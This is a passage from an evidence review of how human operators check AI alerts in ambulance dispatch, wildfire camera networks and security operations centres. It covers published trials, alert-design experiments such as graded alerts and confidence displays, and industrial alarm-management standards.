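| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to the software's alert | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Average time to the dispatcher's recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
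| Dispatcher gave resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to those instructions | 151 seconds | 149 seconds |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 2.6 percentage points more cardiac arrests, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts, of 1.6 points fewer to 6.8 points more. The alert could therefore have slightly reduced recognition or improved it by a worthwhile amount.

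The trial was also too small to reliably detect the improvement that was possible. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, the gap between software and dispatchers in an earlier study. But dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of cardiac arrests, so even perfect recognition would have been a gain of only 9.5 points.

### Why a more accurate recogniser did not help more

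In most of these calls, the dispatcher did not need the alert. The trial could include only arrests that the software had flagged, and the caller's answers that triggered the flag often made the arrest obvious to the dispatcher too. When a caller says that the patient is unconscious and has blue lips, the dispatcher has the same information as the software. Dispatchers failed to recognise about 250 arrests across all the processed calls, but only 54 of those were among the 654 calls in the comparison. Zicari and colleagues, who include two of the trial's researchers, report that the software and the dispatchers missed the same patients, although the software missed fewer. Combining two detectors helps less when they make the same mistakes, as the earlier calculations showed.

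The alert also came only a little before most dispatchers would have recognised the arrest anyway. Dispatchers recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared, and when the system hid the alert, 22 seconds after it would have appeared. Some of the 20 seconds probably went on checking, because dispatchers had been told to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. These are averages, and in an earlier study of recorded calls the software was sometimes minutes ahead of the dispatcher.

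Some dispatchers did not act on correct alerts. In 22 of the 318 calls with a visible alert, the dispatcher never recognised the arrest. Four out of five alerts were false, which may have made dispatchers doubt the true ones. Zicari and colleagues suggest other possible reasons, such as that dispatchers did not notice the alert or did not trust software that gave no explanation. Nobody has tested which of these mattered. Dispatchers had hour-long training sessions at four staff meetings and a month of practice with the alerts, and the researchers later said they should have provided more training.

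Requiring dispatchers to act on every alert might have been worthwhile. Across both groups, they would have recognised the 54 missed arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more full cardiac-arrest responses, each with an ambulance and a physician, to people who were not in cardiac arrest. That is 28 unnecessary responses for each extra arrest recognised, but total emergency ambulance dispatches would have risen by only 2.7%. Whether a service could manage the extra dispatches depends on how often they would make another patient wait for an ambulance.

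Copenhagen began using the software routinely in autumn 2020, before the trial's results came out. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) summarise a later study of its errors in use in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*. The software found 84.5% of cardiac arrests, and 17.1% of its alerts were correct. Neither figure had improved. The arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who reported normal breathing, or language barriers, all of which can mislead a dispatcher too.

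Software for recognising strokes could send even more false alerts. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, tested a model on 2,980 recorded calls to the emergency centre in Bergen, Norway. Using the words of each call and the patient's medical history, the model found 81.0% of strokes but also flagged 20.4% of the other calls. Strokes made up 23% of the test calls, a much higher share than the centre normally receives. Bergen has roughly 650 stroke patients and 56,000 emergency calls a year. If each patient accounted for one call, the model would send about 530 true alerts and 11,300 false ones a year, so fewer than 5% of its alerts would be true.

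The Norwegian model flagged 9 of 14 strokes that operators had missed, which suggests it could sometimes correct them. But it also wrongly flagged a stroke in 32 of the 41 cases where operators had wrongly suspected one. Both samples are small, and no operator has yet used the model during a call.

### Who gets the next ambulance?

A Swedish trial found a small improvement when software helped dispatchers choose between patients. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied two regions where several patients with less urgent problems were often waiting for the same ambulance. When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on screen. In a random half of cases, the software then marked the patient it rated most at risk. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken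 the calls and could overrule the software.

The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later proved the worst, or tied for worst. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of 660 cases with the recommendation and 62.5% of 585 without it. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time.

Dispatchers followed the software's recommendation in 80.9% of cases. When they could not see it, they chose the same patient as the software 54.0% of the time. The recommendation therefore seems to have changed about a quarter of their decisions, but it raised the share of correct decisions by only about six percentage points. If dispatchers had always followed it, 72.2% of their decisions would have been correct, according to an analysis the researchers added after the trial.

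The software also showed whether its confidence was high or low. It marked the right patient in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones. Dispatchers followed it almost equally often in both, at 81.7% and 80.3%, so they did not use the confidence rating to decide when to overrule it.

The evidence for the improvement is weak. The researchers stopped the trial before reaching their planned 1,500 cases because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis. The result was only just statistically significant. They estimated some missing vital signs with a method that includes random variation, so repeating the estimates could change whether the result was significant. Some dispatchers may have entered the same patients again when the software gave no recommendation, which could explain why the groups were unequal. Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of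 bias.

Even so, this software might plausibly help more than the Copenhagen alerts. The Swedish dispatchers did only slightly better than chance without it, so they had much more room to improve. They also asked for the recommendation when they were ready to decide, instead of receiving an alert in the middle of a conversation.

### Sending fewer ambulances in Seattle

Seattle uses AI to find callers who may not need an ambulance straight away. Since December 2023, software from Corti, the Danish company behind the Copenhagen system, has analysed the fire department's 911 medical calls and prompted dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reports that dispatchers make the final decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt.

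Corti announced in 2024 that transfers to the nurse line had risen by 50%, but the fire department later corrected this to 32%. Neither figure shows whether the extra callers were people a nurse could help or people who needed an ambulance. To find out, the department would have to follow up transferred callers and compare them with similar callers from before the prompts began.

The department also hoped the prompts would reduce differences between dispatchers in how often they used the nurse line, but Michael Sayre, the department's medical director, who co-authored the Copenhagen trial, said this did not happen. Sayre still said "we have now validated that this AI system can work" and proposed using it for more serious calls. The department told Beekman it had no figures on whether the AI improved outcomes for callers.

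### AI that answers the telephone

Some centres now let AI speak to callers, mainly on non-emergency lines. *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) describes an agent that will answer the Boulder police's non-emergency line to give dispatchers more time for urgent calls. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports a phased introduction at a regional centre, with support for several languages. In New Orleans, city officials confirmed in August 2026 that an AI voice agent had answered one category of 911 calls since 2023 (ComplianceHub.Wiki, 2026).

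It is unclear how common these agents are. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications staff. That figure covers every kind of AI, such as transcription and translation, and includes centres that were only evaluating it.

There is little published research on how well AI agents handle real emergency callers. Lee and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of AI in ambulance call-taking and dispatch, and none tested an agent that answered real emergency calls. The closest used simulated conversations, in which the AI gave appropriate advice 91% of the time. In another study, GPT-4o Mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, agreed with paramedics on 76.5% of its decisions about which request was most urgent. Agreement rose to 93.8% when the paramedics were unanimous, so the model did best on the cases where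 people needed the least help deciding. Newer models may do better. The review covered only journal articles, so it would have left out any evaluations that cities or companies published themselves.

An agent's most dangerous error is to treat an emergency as routine, because no dispatcher may then hear the call. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calls to a non-emergency line are emergencies, and the agent passes 18 of them to a dispatcher. If it handles every other call correctly, it is right 99.8% of the time but still leaves two people in danger without human help. A centre needs to count these missed transfers separately, by having staff listen to a sample of the calls the agent completed alone. It also needs to measure how long callers wait for a dispatcher after the agent hands them over.

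### Wildfires on camera

California uses AI to find fires that nobody has reported yet. ALERTCalifornia is a camera network that the University of California San Diego runs with CAL FIRE, the state fire agency. According to Government Technology, the network has 1,211 cameras, which each turn a full circle every two minutes and can see about 60 miles on a clear day. When the software detects possible smoke, it alerts a CAL FIRE command centre.

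The alert gives staff more information than many of the security systems described earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Can AI fight wildfires?* (2023) reports that it marks the suspected smoke with a red box. It also includes an estimated location and a percentage of certainty, according to UC San Diego's *AI Fire-Detection Tool Honored with “Innovations in Networking” Award by CENIC*. Before sending anyone, staff can look at live images and replay earlier ones as a time-lapse. Smoke usually stays in view longer than a person climbing a fence, so staff have a better chance of checking it.

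CAL FIRE first tried the software in six command centres in July 2023. In about two months, it correctly identified 77 fires before anyone called 911. The agency told CBS News that, since the software was introduced, AI had detected 40% of fires before a 911 call. Neal Driscoll, who leads ALERTCalifornia, told Gulf News that the sample was still too small to draw conclusions, but CAL FIRE extended the software to all 21 centres in September 2023.

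FireRescue1 reports 7,553 wildfires in CAL FIRE's area over a whole year, probably 2024. The cameras detected 1,668 of them, including 636 before the first 911 call. They were therefore first for 38% of the fires they detected, but for only 8% of all fires. Even 8% is a real contribution, especially at night, when fewer people are awake to see smoke. For example, the software reported a fire near Auburn at 2:33 a.m., before anyone had called.

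These figures count confirmed fires, so they do not show how many alerts were false. *California deploys AI-powered wildfire detection systems*, an article from an IT company, says the early system produced many false alerts from fog, haze, tractor dust and steam. Microsoft says the system now analyses more than seven million images a day and filters out many such errors. Even if the software wrongly flagged only one image in 100,000, staff would receive about 70 false alerts a day. By comparison, the cameras detected fewer than five real fires a day in the year that FireRescue1 describes.

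Microsoft also says that the system has detected a fire as early as two and a half hours before the first 911 call. That is the best case, and a fire service would learn more from the typical lead time and from how long staff took to confirm each alert.

### Did patients and the public benefit?

Neither of the two randomised trials shows whether AI saved lives. The Copenhagen researchers told Zicari and colleagues that measuring patients' outcomes would have required several cities or about eight years. Suppose that recognising an arrest during the call raises a patient's chance of survival by five percentage points. If dispatchers had followed every alert in the Copenhagen trial, they would have saved fewer than three more people in 16 months, too few for a trial of that size to distinguish from chance.

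In a secondary measure, the Swedish trial used hospital admissions and deaths only to judge whether the sickest patient had received the first ambulance. It did not establish whether fewer patients died.

Seattle does not collect the information it would need to detect harm. The city no longer tracks how long callers wait for an ambulance after a transfer to the nurse line, because the ambulance contractor handles those calls, FireRescue1 reported in September 2026. These transfers could be dangerous even before the AI prompts began. In 2022, a retired woman named Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after being transferred and died without receiving care.

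Comparing wildfires that cameras detect first with other wildfires would be misleading, because the camera-detected fires may burn in remote places or start at night, and so could grow larger even if the early alert helped. CAL FIRE's introduction of the software offered a fairer test, because six command centres had it about two months before the other 15. Comparing how fires grew in the two groups of areas, before and during those two months, could have given a first estimate of how much land the alerts saved, though there might have been too few fires in that time for a reliable answer.

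## Which alert designs keep operators' trust in line with reliability?

Grading alerts by how likely they are to be true has the best experimental support. Operators respond to the likely alerts and spend less time on the rest. When there is time, asking operators for their own judgement before showing them the software's can also stop them from following wrong advice. Written explanations of alerts are riskier because they can make a wrong alert more convincing. Most of the evidence comes from students and online participants, and the few tests with professionals are less encouraging.

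### Graded alerts

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed giving detection software more than one threshold, so that an alert could show how likely it was to be true. Their test had only four participants, and the extra information helped only when participants' other work was demanding.

In the earlier video example, the software sends 1,009.5 alerts on an average day, of which 9.5 are true. If a second threshold put 100 of them, including 8 true ones, into a high grade, high-grade alerts would be 8% reliable and the other 909.5 less than 0.2% reliable. At 30 seconds per check, an operator could go through the high grade in 50 minutes and find eight incidents. Checking the low grade would take more than seven and a half hours and find one or two more. Grading doesn't reduce the number of false alerts, but it shows the operator which alerts to check first. However, an operator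 who never reached the low grade would miss an average of 1.5 incidents a day that the software had detected.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested graded alerts with 60 people in the simulated chemical plant described earlier. Both versions of the alarm system flagged 68 of every 100 containers. One version showed every alert in red. The other showed 16 in red, 14 of them correct, and 52 in amber with a message that the container was "possibly" faulty. Half the participants could open a picture that showed whether a container was faulty.

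| What participants did | Ungraded alerts | Graded: red | Graded: amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responded, when they could not check | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Checked first, when they could | 92% | 37% | 92% |
| Accepted without checking, when they could check | 1% | 63% | 1% |

When participants could not check the alerts, those with graded alerts made fewer wrong decisions. When they could check, both groups made equally few wrong decisions, but the graded group had more time for its other task because it skipped many checks on red alerts. The cry-wolf effect shifted to the amber alerts, most of which participants ignored when they could not check them. Red alerts carried the opposite risk, because participants accepted most of them unchecked and two of the 16 were false.

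Raising a single threshold may work as well as adding grades. In a later experiment, 60 students worked in the same simulated plant with no way to check alerts. Together, the students and software were better at telling faulty containers from sound ones with a four-grade system or a single stricter threshold than with a single low threshold, but a three-grade system did not help. The stricter threshold also led to the fewest missed faults overall, although the software alone missed more faults at that setting. This is probably because 69% of its alerts were true, compared with 43% at the low threshold, so the students had less reason to ignore them.

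This result may not carry over to rare events, because 30% of the containers in the experiment were faulty. In the video example, only 40% of alerts are true even when the threshold is so strict that the software misses a third of incidents. To reach 69%, a command centre would have to accept even more missed incidents, whereas grading alerts lets it keep the doubtful ones and rank them lower.

Experiments on cockpit traffic alerts found less benefit. Colcombe's dissertation reports that lowering the alert threshold caused more false alerts and harmed people's performance on other tasks, and that three-stage alerts did not offset this harm. But in related experiments by Wickens and Colcombe with student pilots, the stages reflected how close two aircraft would come, which is a measure of danger more than of whether the alert was true. Many severity ratings in cyber security are similarly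 ambiguous. "High" can mean that an attack is likely or that it would be serious, and an analyst needs to know which.

Some organisations don't want grades at all, as the New York police showed when they rejected ShotSpotter's "probable gunfire" label.

### Confidence displays

A confidence display gives each alert its own number or bar, which can change as evidence arrives. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested one with 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator, where an aid advised them how to respond to ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change during the flight. The pilots with the changing display stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a first response that was not working.

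The closest test to a camera room is a simulation in *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance* (Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore, 2013). Participants detected and tracked people on video using software that gave different levels of information about its confidence. When that information was reliable, participants' workload fell and they had more attention to spare for a second task. This is a benefit in a busy room, but lower workload doesn't show that operators catch more of the software's mistakes. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) also found lower workload when AI gave recommendations in a simulated control room with 47 participants, but warned that the AI could encourage over-reliance.

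Professionals may also ignore confidence ratings, as the Swedish ambulance dispatchers did, but the dispatchers' software was only about 11 percentage points more accurate when its confidence was high. Participants in the chemical plant had a much better reason to treat red and amber alerts differently, because 88% of red alerts were true, compared with a far smaller share of amber ones.

An alert's wording can suggest confidence even when it gives no number. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people sort simulated security alerts with an AI's help. Participants accepted recommendations more readily when the wording was assertive, and moved towards automatic acceptance sooner when most recommendations were high-confidence. The paper gives neither the number of participants nor figures for these effects, so the effects are better treated as a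 hypothesis. Designers can still easily avoid the risk by having the software write "confirmed attack" only when the attack has been confirmed.

### Checking the confidence score

A display of wrong numbers, such as the 90% score alleged in the Kenwood lawsuit, will miscalibrate an operator who believes it. A centre can find out what its software's "90%" means by collecting past alerts with known outcomes, grouping them by score and counting how many were true. The result is a reliability table. Here is an invented one for 650 alerts:

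| Confidence the software gave | Alerts | True alerts | Share that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 400 | 24 | 6% |
| 70–89% | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| 90–100% | 50 | 20 | 40% |

This software's ranking is useful because alerts with higher scores are more often true, but the percentages it shows are far too high. The centre could keep the ranking and replace "90%" on the screen with "about 4 in 10 alerts like this are true". With only 50 alerts in the top row, the real share could be from about 28% to 54%, so showing "40.0%" would be falsely precise.

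The table needs outcomes for alerts that operators dismissed as well as those they acted on. If nobody follows up the dismissed ones, some true alerts will count as false. Unresolved cases can make the table almost useless, as they would for New York's gunshot alerts.

A table that is correct for one site can also be wrong for another. Suppose the software moves to a station where incidents are ten times rarer, but its scores otherwise behave the same way. The top row would then have 2 true alerts for every 30 false ones, instead of 20, so the share of true alerts would fall from 40% to about 6%. A centre would need a new table for each kind of site and whenever the vendor changes the software.

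*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes matching the trust signals on an analyst's screen to the decision the analyst has to make. So far the evidence comes from simulations, and a test with 25 students and 15 practitioners is planned.

### Telling operators how often the system is wrong

The easiest approach is to tell operators the system's average reliability, which helps them decide how much to trust alerts in general but not which alerts to doubt. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) gives the best evidence of how professionals use such a figure. Security analysts each judged 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Fifty-two analysts worked without AI, while another 56 saw an AI agent's verdict on each email and could read its reasons. The analysts with AI knew that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts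 and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each set of emails, one "malicious" and one "not malicious".

| Email | AI's verdict | Wrong answers without AI | Wrong answers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious | Not malicious | 17% | 46% |

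Analysts who used the AI missed nearly half of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared. The differences for emails that the AI flagged as malicious were not statistically significant.

Relying on a "not malicious" verdict was partly reasonable. Analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless email, so answering "malicious" earned more points on average only when the chance that the email was malicious was above 20%. After the AI cleared an email, that chance was 5%, and an analyst needed fairly strong contrary evidence to raise it above 20%. At the rates in the table, both groups would find about 4.1 of the five malicious emails in a set, but analysts with the AI would wrongly flag about three harmless emails, compared with seven for analysts without it. The AI mainly changed which attacks the analysts missed. That could still matter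 to security, because an attacker who learns which malicious emails the AI misses can send more like them.

Microsoft sells the agent and employs Bono. The agent normally closes emails it classifies as harmless without showing them to an analyst, and Bono supports this because analysts tend to agree with those classifications. But the analysts in the trial caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, and automatic closure would catch none. The headline result, 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute, assumes automatic closure and an agent that makes no mistakes. With the error rates used in the trial and more malicious emails, the figure falls to 3.1.

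A description of when the system fails helps operators decide what to check. An operator who knows that the software confuses cleaning equipment with abandoned bags can check whether the flagged object is a mop bucket. Using the description adds little time per alert, but someone has to keep it up to date.

General warnings have had mixed results. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people chose job applicants with an AI's help. They checked its recommendations more thoroughly if they had read that the system could make errors, but not if they had read that they were responsible for the decision. In the earlier experiment with images of dark and light cells, a warning made little difference while people were receiving advice. Seeing an aid fail seems to work better, as it did for the life-support students.

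Feedback after each case lets operators learn how reliable the alerts are. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants practised on 60 containers, with a sound after every wrong decision, and then treated red and amber alerts very differently. Learning from feedback is much harder when real events are rare. In the video example, an operator who checks 200 low-grade alerts has a 72% chance of finding no true ones. From experience alone, that operator could reasonably conclude that low-grade alerts are always false. A centre can correct this by pooling the outcomes from all its operators over several months.

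Feedback can mislead operators if they get it only after some decisions. A patrol reports what it found, but usually nobody reports back on an alert the operator dismissed. Operators therefore hear about unnecessary dispatches much more often than wrong dismissals, which may teach them to dismiss too many alerts.

The order of successes and failures may matter too. Malamas and Koutras report that participants who saw misleading recommendations early still distrusted the AI after it improved. But they also say that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how they distinguished these participants from the rest. In the better-documented life-support experiments, trust recovered slowly after an early error.

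### Do explanations help people check or persuade them?

An explanation helps operators check an alert if it points to evidence they can examine. A box around an object on the screen does this and saves the operator from searching the picture. It can also draw attention away from everything outside the box, such as a bag's owner standing a few metres away. RATP and SNCF disagreed about such marks in the French trial.

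*Hotspot* describes a surveillance display that builds unreliable computer-vision detections into the video. In experiments, people did surveillance tasks better with this display than with plain video or basic computer-vision support. This supports marking where the software found something, but it doesn't establish whether the marks make operators less likely to reject a false alert. Testing that would require comparing how operators respond to the same false alerts with and without marks.

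Written reasons are harder to evaluate because they can be convincing even when they can't be checked. An analyst can check "This address appears on a list of known attackers" by looking up the address, but "This behaviour is highly consistent with an attack" only repeats the verdict.

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) compared four styles of explanation with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. The "what if" style showed what would have changed the AI's recommendation, for example if an address had not been on a list of known threats.

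| Explanation | Correct answers | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| "What if" | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Written reasons were the fastest, but less experienced participants sometimes accepted them without question. The "what if" style took 4.5 seconds longer and was the most tiring, probably because people had to work through the AI's logic. Combining a confidence display with optional reasons gave the highest accuracy, although the difference from "what if" was not statistically significant.

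The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any style was better than none. It also doesn't report accuracy separately for the cases in which the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy can rise even if people accept more of the AI's errors. Its "trust calibration" measure is a questionnaire about how much people trust the system, so a higher score means more trust, whether or not the system is reliable. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security company.

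In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 security staff and interviewed 24. Participants were consistently willing to accept outputs from less accurate AI if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This is reasonable if the evidence lets analysts catch the extra errors, but dangerous if it only looks relevant. In Bono's trial, the researchers gave each wrong verdict a reason that seemed to fit the email, and the professionals often agreed when that verdict was "not malicious". The trial didn't test wrong verdicts without reasons, so the verdict alone might have had the same effect.

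One alternative is to give operators the evidence without a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that suggests which information to examine and presents evidence for and against each type of attack. Thirteen people who were not security analysts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and 24% faster when the assistant made its suggestions all at once. This is promising, but the study was small, and professionals may already know which information to examine.

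### CSIRO's trial with security analysts

Analysts at the security company eSentire seemed to want evidence more than verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4, a large language model. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), a study by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, with eSentire, examined 3,090 queries that 45 volunteer analysts submitted over ten months from May 2023. About 31% concerned computer commands, often in the form "what does this do?", and 22% asked for help with writing. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

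The researchers conclude that analysts prefer to make the decision themselves. But the model had no access to the company's security systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. Because the model lacked most of the evidence, analysts had little reason to ask it for a verdict. If it had been connected to the alerts, the share of requests for a verdict might have been much higher.

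An explanation can also contain an unrequested verdict. When analysts asked GPT-4 what a command did, it often described suspicious behaviour and the risks it implied. If that description is wrong, the analyst may reach the wrong conclusion while feeling that the judgement was their own.

The trial didn't measure whether analysts became faster or more accurate. Use varied widely, from one analyst who submitted about 600 queries to a low-use group of 34. One analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, while others carried on despite errors. CSIRO's next study will cover two years of data and include analysts' own accounts, according to its *AI cybersecurity study*.

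Newer systems collect the evidence themselves, so the risk becomes an incomplete search rather than a wrong explanation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested AI systems on 1,247 security alerts and found that they dismissed attacks more often when they had retrieved no records. A redesigned system always retrieved some records before deciding on an attack, although an average of 1.17 of its 4.32 searches per alert still returned nothing. An analyst who sees only "no malicious activity found" can't tell whether the AI examined the records or failed to find any. Listing each search and what it returned would show which happened, with little extra effort.

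In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), 25 security staff described now worrying less about false alerts and more about missing attacks because they rely too much on AI. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a test with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries written entirely by AI often left out critical details or introduced errors. Omissions are hard to spot from the summary alone, so analysts need a quick way to open the original records.

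### Own judgement first

A wrong alert has less chance to shape what operators notice if they commit to their own answer before seeing it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this design and two others in 2021 with 199 people using an AI to help replace ingredients in meals. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these three groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most, so operators may look for ways around them.

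Later results support a smaller claim, that answering before seeing the software's advice can make people less likely to follow it. In the medicine puzzles by Swaroop and colleagues, people under a countdown followed fewer poor suggestions when they had answered first, but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists, 19 of whom took part, were less likely to agree with the AI if they gave a provisional answer first, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first may therefore reduce trust in general without helping people tell good advice from bad. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the software is right and how much harm its errors do.

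Camera alerts allow only a partial version of this design, because an operator who receives an alert already knows that the software has found something. The screen could still play the clip without a label or score, and show the software's answer only after the operator has entered what they see. ShotSpotter's reviewers have worked partly this way since the company removed the confidence rating from their screens.

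Software can also force a check, for instance by disabling the "accept" button until the operator opens a second camera. The operator may still not take in what the camera shows. Many of the life-support students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed, and a "verify" prompt did not significantly reduce errors in Skitka's flight experiment. It might work better to ask a question that operators can answer only by looking at the picture, such as whether anyone is standing near the bag. This would need testing, because operators could learn to answer by habit too.

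In the video example, an extra 14 seconds on each of 42 alerts an hour would add up to almost ten minutes, raising the share of an operator's time spent on alerts from 35% to 51%. A centre could limit the delay by requiring an independent judgement only before serious actions, such as sending armed officers.

These designs are unusable when operators don't have time to look, answer, see the advice and still act before the deadline. They are also a poor choice when the delay does more harm than the mistakes it prevents. During a cardiac arrest, a 14-second delay could reduce the patient's chance of survival by about 2%, based on the earlier estimate of 10% a minute. The dispatcher can send an ambulance first and check the case while it is on its way, because a false alert then wastes only part of a journey. A missile crew can't safely fire first and check later, because it may not be able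 to call the missile back.

### Which designs have the strongest evidence?

This ranking gives most weight to experiments that measured how people treated correct and incorrect alerts, and less to surveys and overall accuracy.

| Rank | Design | Evidence | Tests with professionals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Graded alerts | Controlled experiments show different responses to each grade, with some conflicting results on overall performance | Swedish dispatchers barely responded to a high or low confidence label | Operators neglect low-grade alerts |
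| 2 | Own judgement first | Several experiments found that people followed fewer wrong suggestions | Veterinary radiologists agreed less with both right and wrong advice | About 14 seconds per decision in one experiment |
| 3 | Experience of the system's errors | Good results with students over a few hours, and mixed results for warnings alone | None of the experiments described here | More time spent checking |
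| 4 | Changing confidence display | One strong simulator experiment, and a CCTV simulation that found lower workload | 30 instructor pilots, with good results | Wrong numbers mislead operators |
| 5 | Marked triggers, or evidence without a verdict | Small or early studies | CSIRO observed 45 analysts but did not measure their accuracy | Attention may narrow to what the software selected |
| 6 | Verdict with written reasons | No clear evidence that reasons help people catch errors | Analysts in Bono's trial missed more of the attacks that the AI had cleared | A wrong verdict becomes more convincing |
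| 7 | Average reliability alone | Pilots did worse with this than with changing confidence | Bono's analysts knew the averages and still missed those attacks | Operators can't tell which alert to doubt |

The gap between the top two designs is small, and graded alerts rank first partly for practical reasons. The software already calculates a score for each alert, so showing a grade adds almost no time, while having operators answer first slows every decision. A working control room could easily test grades by showing them on a random half of alerts for a few months. It would then need to compare how many true alerts operators acted on in each half, including those graded low.

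## What must a centre do, and what does the law require, for human review to work?

For human review to work, a centre must limit alerts to the number its staff can check, test whether staff catch errors, and let them stop a response. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require staff to have the training and authority to overrule some kinds of software. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that staff must catch.

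### Alarm limits in refineries and chemical plants

Process plants had too many alarms long before camera rooms did. In July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. The UK's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion.

An industry association published a guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The International Society of Automation followed with a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009, and a similar international standard, IEC 62682, appeared in 2014. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of a fault or abnormal condition that needs a timely response from the operator, so a message that needs no response should not be an alarm.

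Under the guidance, an average of about six alarms an hour per operator is very likely to be acceptable, and about 12 is the most one person can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood, which should happen less than 1% of the time. An alarm's priority should depend on how serious the consequences are and how soon the operator must act, with about 80% of alarms rated low, 15% medium and 5% high.

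Operators can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which silences it for a limited time and leaves a record. Software can also silence alarms that make no sense in the plant's current state, such as low flow through a pump that staff have deliberately switched off. To remove useless alarms permanently, a team writes down what each alarm on the list means, what the operator should do and what happens if nobody acts. Staff also regularly review the ten most frequent alarms, which should make up no more than about 5% of the total.

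### Which limits suit security work?

The rule that every alarm needs a response also works well for security alerts. Applying it would have led RATP to question most of the 1,211 correct but unneeded alerts about closed areas. TfL applied much the same rule when it removed the alert for train drivers walking through a platform gate. A list of the most frequent alerts is also easy to produce and will quickly reveal a badly placed camera.

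Shelving, which temporarily silences an alarm, would have helped SNCF's operators, who could not pause a camera while a maintenance team worked in front of it. But it is riskier in a security centre than in an industrial plant, because an intruder might wait until someone silences the alarm. A security centre therefore needs short time limits on shelving, which should cover only the affected zone and type of event.

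The hourly limits come mainly from practical experience in process plants and have much weaker support elsewhere. The alert rate in Cannes was about ten times the upper limit. At Willesden Green the rate was well below the lower limit, but supervisors left more than a third of alerts unacknowledged, so a low rate doesn't guarantee a response.

A limit on working time would suit security centres better than a limit on the number of alerts. Twelve alerts an hour fill the hour if each takes five minutes, the pace Erbacher assumed for cyber security analysts, but only six minutes of it if each takes 30 seconds.

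The 80/15/5 split has no comparable evidence in security either, where an alert's priority should also reflect how likely it is to be true.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

Airports test their X-ray screeners during normal work. Threat image projection inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the system shows that the threat was artificial and records whether the screener found it.

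A command centre could insert test alerts in the same way. Clips of real incidents would show how often operators dismiss true alerts, and clips of harmless scenes that once fooled the software would show how often they accept false ones. The system would have to intercept each test after the operator's decision, so that no patrol car sets off, and hold tests back when real alerts are waiting.

Tests may also make reviewers better at their work. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had shown that people miss rare targets, and in 2007 they reported that short periods with frequent targets and feedback helped people find rare ones afterwards. The benefit depends on realistic tests, because operators will learn to recognise test clips that look different from live video. The results will then measure only how well operators spot tests.

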